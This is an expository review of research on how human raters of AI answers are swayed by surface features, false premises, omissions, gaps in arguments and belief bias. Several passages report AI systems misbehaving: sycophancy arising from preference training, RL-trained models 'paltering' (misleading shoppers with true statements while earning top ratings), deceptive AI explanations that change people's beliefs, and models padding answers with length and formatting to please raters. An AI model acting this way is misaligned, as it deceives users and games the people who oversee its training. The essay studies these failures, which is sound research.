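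The brain information also made the explanations longer, so length might have produced the whole effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two by writing long and short explanations, each with and without brain information. Students and Mechanical Turk workers rated them from −3 to 3. Brain information raised the average rating by 0.23 points and extra length raised it by 0.22, independently of each other. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones, so quality affected the ratings about three times as much as either surface feature did.

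In a second experiment, people chose between a good and a circular explanation or said that the two were equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. A third experiment found that technical terms such as "parietal lobe" had no more effect than plain references to the brain. In experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that brain-related text made both good and circular explanations more appealing, and that adding images of brain scans had no further effect.

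The size of the effect depends on who reads the explanation and which finding it explains. Väth and colleagues had 430 people with different levels of expertise rate explanations online, and brain information raised ratings mainly among the less expert. But the experts were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some of them rated circular explanations highly.

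The same team also collected ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students over about 15 years, using only the finding about other people's knowledge. On a scale from −2 to 2, the rating of the good explanation fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when it included the brain sentence, while the rating of the circular one barely changed. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments and 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople overall.

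### Bold type, vocabulary and citations

Public rankings offer many more judgments than experiments do, but nobody holds the content constant. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with differences in style:

P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + Σ γ<sub>f</sub> Δ<sub>f</sub>)

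Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength *s*, and σ turns the total into a probability. Δ<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as bold type, measured in standard deviations, and γ<sub>f</sub> is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the answers do not differ in style, this reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

In the model with all the features included, answers with one standard deviation more bold type had 11% higher odds of winning, which would shift an even contest to about 52.6% against 47.4%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, and greater length with 8.3%. The association with length was much stronger among short answers (44.6%) than among long ones (6.3%), which suggests that voters care less about extra text once an answer is long enough.

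These differences are small in a single vote, but a model that always uses a lot of bold type benefits in every vote. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. Bold type may help readers find what they need, and better models may organise their answers better. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that doesn't use votes, was 0.717 before adjustment, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting (a difference well within chance) and 0.635 after adjustment for everything. If style only distorted the votes, the correlation should have risen. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment with fixed content could separate bias from quality, and they recommend publishing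 both rankings.

*WorldPM* (2025), a study of how to model human preferences at large scale, used other preference data and found instead that length had more influence than formatting. Researchers who choose between answers in their own field may not favour longer ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions, and found no reliable effect of length.

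Hou and colleagues mainly studied whether citations impress raters. A response with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 choices, raters with PhD-level training were less likely to choose a response when its in-text citations did not match its reference list, so they evidently did more than count references. But these raters had access to the cited sources and the training to read them, so we can infer little from the results about how an untrained rater would react to an invented reference.

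Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in a model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compared models trained with different reward models. After training with a reward model based on English-language preferences, a model wrote much longer answers, with more headings, bold type and lists, whereas one trained with a reward model based on multilingual preferences wrote slightly shorter answers than before. The paper's tentative explanation is that the English-language raters favoured length, and that reinforcement learning then pushed the answers well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data.

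### Agreement with the rater

An experimenter can vary whether a text agrees with its reader by keeping the text fixed and changing the reader. Goldberg and colleagues came close to this when they asked researchers to rate reviews of their own papers. The researchers rated reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, on the same seven-point scale as before. The analysis accounted for the reviews' length and their quality as judged by people other than the authors.

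That is more than twice the effect of the padding, but the evidence is observational. Authors who know their paper well may spot mistakes in a hostile review that outsiders miss. They also have more at stake than a paid rater reading an essay about, say, tax policy.

Sycophancy in AI models means telling users what they want to hear. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising models for human preferences can make them less truthful and more sycophantic. To test raters directly, researchers could give the same argument to people who accept its conclusion and people who reject it, and ask both groups to mark its faulty steps.

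### Halo and order effects

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they showed workers some answers to a different request. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the request, and the workers had instructions to judge each fault separately. The researchers suspect that workers decided an answer was bad and then expected it to have other errors.

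The halo effect may favour fluent AI answers. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that raters may take a well-written answer to be accurate. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, they found nine that used rating scales to judge whether AI answers were factually correct and complete. Their framework of recommendations for human evaluation places raters' psychological biases under user experience, one of its six areas.

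Elangovan and colleagues also warn about anchoring, which is relying too much on what one sees first, and advise researchers to shuffle the order of the answers. Order made no visible difference in the French votes, where the first answer won 49.94% of the time. But in Hosking and colleagues' study, when workers checked a text for particular errors before giving an overall score, their scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of workers who gave only a score.

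### Is ease of reading the common cause?

Elangovan and colleagues attribute much of this to **processing fluency**, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. They cite psychology experiments in which people were more likely to believe statements that were easy to process, such as ones they had come across before. On this account, raters mistake the feeling of easy reading for a sign that a text is true or useful. That would fit the appeal of headings and bold type, and the lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment who praised passages for flowing well. It could also explain the padded reviews, because the padding repeated what the reader had already seen.

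Ease of reading does not easily explain other results. If it made texts seem true, workers should have missed more factual errors in simple answers. Hosking and colleagues' workers reported errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and they gave the complex answers slightly higher quality scores. In the French votes, readability had little association with winning after the model accounted for the other features. Ease of reading also does not easily explain the effect of adding a sentence about the frontal lobe, which makes an explanation harder to read, or of writing "I am sure" instead of "I am not sure", which is no easier to read.

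A simpler account is that raters treat surface features as signs of a knowledgeable or careful author. Steyvers and colleagues similarly suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and used cues such as length to guess whether the answer was right. This account explains the effects of confidence, length and brain science, but it explains less about the effect of prose that merely flows. To separate the two accounts, a researcher could print the same words in clear and in faint type and see whether the ratings change. None of the experiments above varied ease of reading on its own.

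### When a surface feature is good evidence

People often have good reason to trust a confident author. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis is more likely to be right than one who hesitates, if both usually know how much they know. Bayes' rule shows how much a confident tone should count:

P(right | confident) / P(wrong | confident) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(confident | right) / P(confident | wrong)

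Suppose an AI model is right 60% of the time and sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 75% chance of being right, and a hesitant one about 33%, so a rater who can't check the facts would judge better by considering tone. Now suppose training makes the model sound confident in 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The last fraction in the formula becomes 1, and a confident answer is right only 60% of the time. A rater who still trusts confident answers as much as before is making an error, even though the same habit used to help.

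Steyvers and colleagues' data show that tone can help people judge whether a model's answer is right. The probability a model gave to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only about 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who saw the models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with answers the model gave a low probability, people's estimates separated right from wrong answers better than with the ordinary explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy.

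A valid cue can still mislead a rater who has better evidence at hand. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to look facts up, and a search result is better evidence of a date than the sentence's tone. The conference reviewers could see for themselves what a review covered. A mention of brain scans may even be a fair sign that the writer has studied psychology, but that training doesn't make a circular explanation any less circular.

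## Do raters notice answers that mislead or miss the point?

Raters usually notice when an answer is off topic. They often miss a false assumption in a question, even one that contradicts a fact they know. They also barely agree on which true answers are misleading. When they can see what an answer leaves out, most notice the omission, but many still call the answer right if "wrong" is the only other choice.

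### What readers expect of an answer

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. He set out what this involves in four maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you have good reason to think true.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

*Not What, But How* (2026) uses these maxims to judge AI responses, and notes that they do not measure factual correctness. A response can be relevant, clear and the right length but still give a wrong date.

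Listeners also use the maxims to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. In an example from Katsos and Bishop (2011), *Pragmatic tolerance*, Mary asks Jane whether she danced with John and Bill, and Jane replies that she danced with John. Mary expects Jane to mention Bill if she danced with him too, so she concludes that Jane didn't dance with him. Linguists call this unstated conclusion an implicature. If Jane danced with both men, her reply is true but leaves Mary with a false belief.

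Four pragmatic flaws follow from the maxims:

- Irrelevance: someone asks how to wash a wool jumper, and the answer explains how farmers shear sheep.
- Too little information: someone asks what you got for Christmas, and you say "A gift", an example from *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025).
- A false presupposition: an answer explains why Napoleon won at Waterloo, where he lost.
- A true statement that implies something false: the seller of a car that crashed last month says that it had no accidents last year.

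A false presupposition often comes from the person asking, and the AI model's answer leaves it uncorrected. The rater then has to notice the error in the question before judging the answer.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this **Moses illusion** in 1981, and *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis by Büttner (2002), tabulates two decades of experiments on it. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people missed the error 52.3% of the time. When the researchers turned the questions into statements to judge true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. The first experiment had only four such questions and showed each for five seconds, while the statements came in a paper booklet, so the change from questions to statements may not explain the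 whole difference.

Other experiments in Büttner's table show what makes the error easier to catch:

| Error harder to notice | Missed | Error easier to notice | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word closely related to the right one | 29% | Wrong word less closely related | 16% |
| Sentence emphasises another word ("It was …") | 34.1% | Sentence emphasises the wrong word | 9.2% |
| Instructions balance speed and accuracy | 32.9% | Instructions stress accuracy | 18.3% |

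Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, point out that people overlook the error and later show that they know the story is about Noah, so ignorance does not explain the illusion. Refreshing their memory hardly helps. In a 1990 experiment by Reder and Cleeremans, people who had just memorised the relevant facts missed 34% of the errors, compared with 40% for people who had not.

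According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that readers quickly compare a question with what they remember, and inspect it closely only if something fails to match. Moses passes the quick check because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure whom God gave commands involving water. The illusion disappears when Moses is replaced with Richard Nixon, who doesn't match. A similar name alone can also produce the illusion. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000), people usually accepted a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, though they knew he was a jazz musician. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) offers a newer account, in which readers have both a correct and an incorrect intuition, and their response depends on how the two interact.

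Readers can overlook nonsense if it fits the context. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. In one version of the question, 26% noticed the problem for a plane crash and 80% for a bicycle crash, presumably because people associate burials more with plane crashes. When the question was about "the surviving dead", only 23% noticed.

Raters of AI answers are at a further disadvantage because they have to do more than look for errors. In Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), people who only had to look for errors caught 62% of the faulty questions, while people who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. According to Büttner's table, this difference is at least partly due to response bias, meaning that people who were only looking for errors were readier to object to any question. Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught more errors when errors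 were more common, so a rater who sees one false premise in a hundred questions is likely to do worse than people in these experiments.

### Experts in their own field

If readers miss errors because they match a question to memory quickly and carelessly, they might still notice errors in facts they have used for years. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested this with graduate students of biology and history. The students answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question was which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in. The forty-niners actually went to California in 1849 to look for gold.

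Every student was an expert in one field and an outsider in the other, and students were less susceptible to the illusion in their own field. A difference in carefulness between the historians and the biologists would not explain this, because the more careful group would have caught more errors in both fields. Students were also less likely to repeat an error from their own field when they answered questions later, which matters because a rater who misses a false premise may come to believe it.

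But the students still missed errors in their own field, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the wrong words, so they probably hadn't just skipped over them. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge truth by shortcuts instead of recalling the fact, because the shortcuts usually give the right answer. A developer who hires historians to rate answers about history should therefore expect them to miss fewer false premises, but still miss some. The experiment tested only subject knowledge, so it doesn't show whether people who check texts for a living would do better.

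### Flaws that a yes/no verdict hides

People may notice an omission and let it pass, unlike a false premise. Katsos and Bishop showed this with a cartoon character, Mr Caveman, who was learning English. In one story, a mouse picked up all the carrots, and Mr Caveman said it had picked up some of them, which is true but incomplete.

When 20 children aged five and six were asked whether such answers were right or wrong, they rejected only 29% of them. Earlier researchers had taken results like this to mean that young children lack the skill to notice the problem. All 20 adults objected, although some did so indirectly, with replies such as "yes, but he also painted the heart".

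The researchers then asked 18 other children to reward the same answers with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. Sixteen consistently gave the middle strawberry to the incomplete answers, and the other two mostly gave the smallest. Ten adults gave the middle one every time. The children had noticed the flaw but did not think it serious enough to call the answer wrong. Katsos and Bishop call this **pragmatic tolerance**. In a study from psychologist Walter Schaeken's laboratory, each child judged the same sentences on both kinds of scale, and these children also chose the middle options more often for incomplete statements.

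Adults show the same tolerance. In *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (Jasbi, Waldon and Degen, 2019), 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged a blindfolded character's guesses about picture cards. Some cards showed a cat and a dog, and the character said only "There is a cat on the card." Each worker had two to five possible responses.

| Responses offered | Chose "wrong" | Chose anything below "right" |
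|---|---|---|
| wrong, right | 14% | 14% |
| wrong, neither, right | 8% | 20% |
| wrong, kinda wrong, kinda right, right | 2% | 73% |
| wrong, kinda wrong, neither, kinda right, right | 2% | 76% |

Workers approved the incomplete guess without reservation in 86% of verdicts when they had two options, but in only 24% when they had five. Almost all of them still chose "right" when the card showed only a cat, so they had not simply become stricter. The labels mattered more than the number of options, since few workers chose "neither" but most chose "kinda right" when it was available. A three-point scale with a neutral middle would therefore have hidden most of the objections.

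Schulz and Wonnacott (2024), in *Pragmatic competence and pragmatic tolerance in foreign language acquisition*, found no difference between native English speakers and competent German learners of English on either type of scale, which is reassuring for anyone hiring raters to work in a second language. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Kissine and De Brabanter, in which people judged sentences like "Some elephants have trunks" and then chose a paraphrase. Even people who had rejected the sentence mostly chose the literal paraphrase, which does not imply that other elephants lack trunks. They apparently objected because the sentence was odd, not because they noticed what it falsely implied. So a low score for an incomplete answer doesn't prove that the rater saw how it could mislead.

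A graded scale can only reveal flaws that the rater has noticed. Here everyone could see the carrots and the cards, but people rating an AI answer often can't see what it describes.

### AI answers that accept a false premise

The closest evidence on AI answers to questions with a false premise comes from doctors. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three oncologists scored answers to 25 questions from a cancer support website on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not know whether an answer came from an AI model or from one of the website's social workers. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91, Llama 3.1 405B 3.57 and the social workers 3.20.

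The doctors observed that the models often did not correct patients' false beliefs. One person wrote that their 70-year-old mother had advanced lymphoma and that companions had said she would get no treatment, then asked what to expect. The AI answer described palliative care but did not mention that lymphoma is sometimes curable even at an advanced stage, or that the family should ask a doctor.

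These experts noticed the flaw, and the models still got good average scores. But the averages cover all 25 questions, and Zhu and colleagues do not give separate scores for the answers that accepted a false premise, so the doctors may have marked those answers down heavily. The doctors also rated each answer paragraph by paragraph, which would have encouraged closer reading than a quick overall score.

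In other research on false premises, judges are told what to look for. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) had annotators decide whether a model's answer accepted the false presupposition in a political question. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses an AI judge whose prompt includes both the false presupposition and the correct information. This is a sensible way to measure how often models go along with a false premise, but it doesn't test whether judges would notice the false premise without being told to look for it, which people often fail to do in the Moses illusion.

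Raters might also notice when an answer corrects a premise, and dislike the correction. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their opinion (4.56 on average) than in one that supported it (5.17) or gave a balanced view (5.49). Those chatbots argued about opinions, and people may react differently when a chatbot corrects a plain mistake.

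### True answers that mislead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied **paltering**, which means misleading people with true statements. In one shopping scenario, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The AI has information that two of the three vacuums have one and that the listing for the cheapest does not specify its filter. After reinforcement learning, the AI recommends the cheapest, saying it "may meet your requirement", and praises its price. A rater who sees only the conversation cannot know that the other two certainly have the filter.

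Liang and colleagues report that paltering became much more common after this training, while over 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating. The harm linked to a paltering answer, measured by how well the purchase suited the shopper, also nearly doubled. The trained models come from *RLHS* (2025), in which a language model can stand in for human evaluators. The raters may therefore not have been people, so these results may not show that people reward misleading answers.

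Liang and colleagues also gave 1,200 people a definition of one fault each, such as paltering or vague wording, and asked whether an AI answer contained it. Ten people judged each answer for each fault. They agreed very little on paltering, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11. In some scenarios the AI model had information that the participants never saw, so even a careful reader could only guess whether it had withheld something important.

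When 300 other people saw an AI judge's verdicts on paltering together with its reasons, they agreed with the verdicts 92% of the time. Perhaps people recognise a misleading answer once someone explains what is wrong with it. They may also have deferred to the judge, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that its reasoning probably influenced the participants.

### Which flaws cost an answer points

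Hosking and colleagues found in their experiments that raters penalise refusals and recognise when an answer responds to a different request. Raters find partial irrelevance harder to judge without a comparison, as Karpinska and colleagues' workers did when they read GPT-2's stories on their own.

People may also readily mark unclear or long-winded writing. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), people reported breaches of manner most often, followed by breaches of quantity. But the questionnaire had four items on manner, two each on quantity and quality, and only one on relevance, so people had more chances to report breaches of manner.

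Raters take some credit off an incomplete answer if they can see what is missing and the scale lets them register a mild objection. Even experts often accept false presuppositions. Raters are likely to accept a true but misleading answer whenever they don't know the fact it leaves out.

The evidence on false presuppositions comes mostly from single trivia questions, and the evidence on incomplete answers from cartoons and picture cards. We still need a test of whether people notice, without a warning, that an AI answer has accepted a false premise. For each question with a false premise, researchers could write two answers of equal length, one that accepts the premise and one that corrects it, and have different people rate each. Afterwards they could ask the raters whether the premise was true. Raters who knew it was false but gave the accepting answer full marks and flagged nothing would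 have shown the Moses illusion in a real rating task. For misleading truths, researchers could give half of the raters the facts the answer omits and compare the two groups' scores.

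## Why do readers accept arguments with missing steps?

Some readers accept an argument with a missing step because they never ask what connects two of its statements. Others see the gap and fill it themselves, as mathematicians often do. People are also more likely to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion.

Much of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs, where a single counterexample can show that a step fails. Essays and AI answers rarely allow such a clear test.

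### Checking one step

According to *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), a reader who checks an argument line by line has to notice that a step needs a warrant, infer the warrant the author had in mind, and judge whether it is sound.

A short argument by a student, which Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, analyse line by line, shows how each task can go wrong. The student wanted to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3 as well, for any positive whole number *n*. Slightly shortened, the argument goes:

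1. Let *n*² = 3*x*, where *x* is a whole number.
2. Then *n* × *n* = 3*x*.
3. Thus 3 divides *n*.

Line 2 only rewrites *n*², so it needs no further reason. Line 3 does need one, because we know that 3 divides the product *n* × *n*, but not yet that it divides *n* itself. A reader who sees a 3 in both lines and moves on has failed at the first task.

The student gives no warrant, so the reader has to guess one. It might be "if a number divides a product, it divides one of the factors", which is false because 4 divides 2 × 2 but not 2. Or it might be "if a *prime* number divides a product, it divides one of the factors", which is a standard theorem. Since 3 is prime, line 3 follows from that theorem.

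The reader's verdict therefore depends on what they add to the argument. The text doesn't mention primes. If we replace every 3 with a 4, the argument reads just as smoothly, but its conclusion is false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. Selden and Selden call the argument "The Gap" and count it as invalid, because filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem.

The same tasks apply to the Titanic answer's leap from Captain Smith's experience to the crew's skill with lifeboats. The warrant is harder to judge there because it holds for some captains and not others, and no calculation can show how far to trust it.

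### A feeling of understanding

Selden and Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates taking a course on writing proofs. Each judged four student arguments for the theorem about multiples of 3. One argument was sound, one was "The Gap", and one was full of algebraic mistakes. The fourth proved the converse, that if *n* is a multiple of 3, then *n*² is too.

On first reading, 15 of the students' 32 verdicts were right, which Selden and Selden describe as about chance level. That comparison is a little unfair, because nine of the verdicts were "unsure" and 15 of the 23 definite ones were right. But with so few verdicts, the students could still have got that result by guessing.

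By the end of the interviews, 26 of the students' 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, had asked them to explain their doubts and had answered general questions about proofs, without telling them which arguments were correct. So the students could find many of the flaws when someone prompted them to keep thinking.

The argument for the converse fooled the most students. Only two rejected it at first, and one student wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand. Its algebra is mostly fine, but its second line assumes what it should prove. The students mainly checked symbols and calculations, and seldom asked whether the whole argument led from the right starting point to the right conclusion. They tended to accept a text if they felt they understood it.

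This resembles the effect of processing fluency, but these students were not skimming. One spent 15 minutes on the argument with the algebraic mistakes, then accepted it apart from what he took to be a small slip in notation. The students' descriptions of checking proofs step by step sounded competent but did not predict their verdicts.

### Where students and mathematicians look

Inglis and Alcock compared 18 first-year mathematics students with 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Each person read six purported proofs on a screen for as long as they liked, then judged whether each was valid and stated how sure they were. The first four were the arguments from Selden and Selden's interviews. The researchers introduced these as students' work and the other two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

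| Purported proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several algebraic mistakes | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Sound, according to Selden and Selden | 7 | 11 |
| 3. "The Gap" | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Proves the converse | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Finds the integral of 1/*x* through a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Relies on a false statement about primes | 0 | 8 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected them, but the students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts. The students accepted the other three proofs, which have no clear mistakes, about as often (26 of 54).

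The argument with the missing warrant is an exception. Students accepted it less often than mathematicians did (22% against 42%), although a difference that size could be chance in such small groups. The mathematicians probably accepted it more often because they knew the theorem about primes and could fill in the missing warrant as they read. Readers without that knowledge may sense that something is missing but be unable to tell whether it matters.

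Cameras hidden in the screen recorded where people looked. The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in total reading time, so the mathematicians did not do better just by reading for longer. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulas for about six minutes, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which express most of the logic ("suppose", "thus", "this is a contradiction"). The students' pauses on formulas were also longer, at 433 milliseconds against 343, which suggests that they found the formulas harder to process.

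The mathematicians also shifted their gaze between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 times for the students. Nearly all of the difference came from shifts between consecutive lines. This pattern is consistent with readers going back to the previous line to look for the reason behind a "thus" and then forward again.

To test this interpretation, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of Proof 6 went from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, and students made 5.0 more. The students may therefore have noticed the gaps but put less effort into filling them, which would mean they failed at the second task.

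The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Proof 6 has six steps that need a warrant and only two that don't, so if the figures are totals, a reader who went back more often at every line would also show a larger difference. Eye movements also can't show what a reader concluded after going back. Inglis and Alcock still think the result is strong enough to justify trying training in which readers explain each step to themselves.

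In earlier interviews, several mathematicians had said that they skim a proof for its overall structure before checking the details, but the eye-movement recordings contradicted this. On average, the mathematicians in this experiment had used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually skims first, but her eye movements did not fit that description. Developers should therefore not rely on raters' own accounts of how they check arguments.

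### Gaps that an expert can fill

Proof 6 is an example of a proof broken by one of its steps. It is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. It assumes there are only finitely many, multiplies them together and adds 4. The result, *a*, also leaves remainder 1. The proof then states that every number with remainder 1 is divisible by a prime with remainder 1. None of the listed primes divides *a*, so there must be another one, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

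The statement about divisibility is false, since 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. The construction also fails if the list contains only the prime 5, because *a* is then 5 + 4 = 9 and the method produces no new prime of the right kind. The theorem is true, but no extra sentence can justify this step. A correct proof has to use a different number, such as four times the square of the product, plus 1.

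"The Gap" needs only one added sentence, about primes and products, but mathematicians disagree about whether the author was entitled to leave it out. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged the same four student arguments and some harder ones. They were unanimous on two of the four. Seven accepted the sound proof, and one rejected it because its opening lines were awkward.

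Eight mathematicians judged the argument called "The Gap". Five called it invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the class had already proved. All eight had seen the missing warrant and knew it was true. One who rejected the argument reasoned that nobody would set this exercise for students who already knew the theorem about primes, so the student could not have been entitled to use it.

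Weber also recorded how mathematicians fill gaps. In 77 cases, they doubted a statement at first and then found a reason to accept it. They worked out something close to a full proof in only 15 of those cases. In 33 they were satisfied with an informal argument, and in 19 they relied on examples. A single example was enough in two of those 19 cases.

Checking a claim with examples saves time, and the mathematicians' knowledge of numbers usually guided their choice of examples. But it can also lead readers to accept a false statement. The false claim in Proof 6 holds for 5, 13 and 17, so a reader who tested only those numbers would have accepted it. However, all eight mathematicians in Weber's study and all 12 in Inglis and Alcock's rejected that proof.

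Who experts think wrote an argument affects how hard they try to repair it. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said that they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they were more inclined to assume that an odd statement was wrong if it came from a student. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* tested the effect of authorship on nine mathematicians, whose evaluations of identical arguments shifted when the supposed author changed. A grader who trusts an AI model may therefore work hard to repair its argument and then give the model credit for the repair.

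Larger samples confirm that the disagreement is real, but also suggest that it has limits. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, which suggests that the disagreement came from different standards in different fields as well as from oversights. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

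Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. Many also expected colleagues to disagree with them about the unusual arguments. These results suggest that experts judge plain mistakes and conventional proofs reliably, but are much less reliable when deciding how much an author may leave out.

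### When the reader already believes the conclusion

In most of these experiments the theorem was true, and the readers probably believed it. That belief alone can make a bad argument look better. Psychologists use the term **belief bias** for the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published the best-known experiments on how people's beliefs affect their judgment of arguments in 1983. People read two premises and decided whether a conclusion had to follow. One invalid argument said that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. We know that the conclusion is true, but if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, the premises could still be true and the conclusion would be false.

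| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

People accepted seven in ten invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion and one in ten when they did not. They also accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 18 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and 46 points when it was unbelievable. Evans and his colleagues' results therefore seemed to show that people examine an argument closely only when they doubt its conclusion.

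We can also interpret the table using signal detection theory, treating an invalid argument as a flawed text. The bias *c* is then about 0.89 (towards approval) for believable conclusions and −0.57 (towards objection) for unbelievable ones. Sensitivity also seems to change, with a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones.

The change in d′ may, however, be an artifact of the formula, which assumes that impressions of valid and invalid arguments are equally spread out. If impressions of valid arguments were about 1.7 times as spread out as those of invalid ones, a single level of sensitivity would fit all four percentages, and belief would have changed only the bias.

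Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit tested this possibility with confidence ratings in 2010 and concluded that belief bias is only a response bias. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that other models could explain the ratings as well. Dries Trippas, Simon Handley and Michael Verde then found in 2013 that belief did affect accuracy for complex arguments, though not for simple ones. The dispute matters for the design of rating tasks. If belief changes only the readiness to object, it should not bias comparisons between two arguments for the same conclusion, because it affects both equally. If belief also makes people read less carefully, raters would still miss flaws when comparing the arguments.

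People notice bad logic to some extent even outside the artificial syllogisms used in laboratories. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged news headlines with feedback from an AI system. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, and this weakened the effect of deceptive ones.

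*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 589 people each rated how true 20 headlines seemed, read an AI's feedback and could then change their ratings. Of these people, 300 saw an explanation, and the rest saw only "This is true" or "This is false". GPT-3 had written an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The researchers broke the explanations down into premises and conclusions and classed an explanation as valid if the AI's verdict would follow from it.

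According to one headline, the American news channel Newsmax was planning to expand to profit from support for Donald Trump. One explanation given in support of the headline was that Newsmax had backed Trump and had hired a former Trump campaign manager. Both could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand, so a reader needs a further reason to infer the headline from them.

The result is consistent with that of Evans and colleagues, who also found that validity raised acceptance. But the headline experiment doesn't show whether people recognised the leaps, because they rated the headlines and weren't asked whether an explanation supported its verdict. An invalid explanation may also persuade less because it contains less relevant information. The valid and invalid explanations were different texts, so they may have differed in other ways too.

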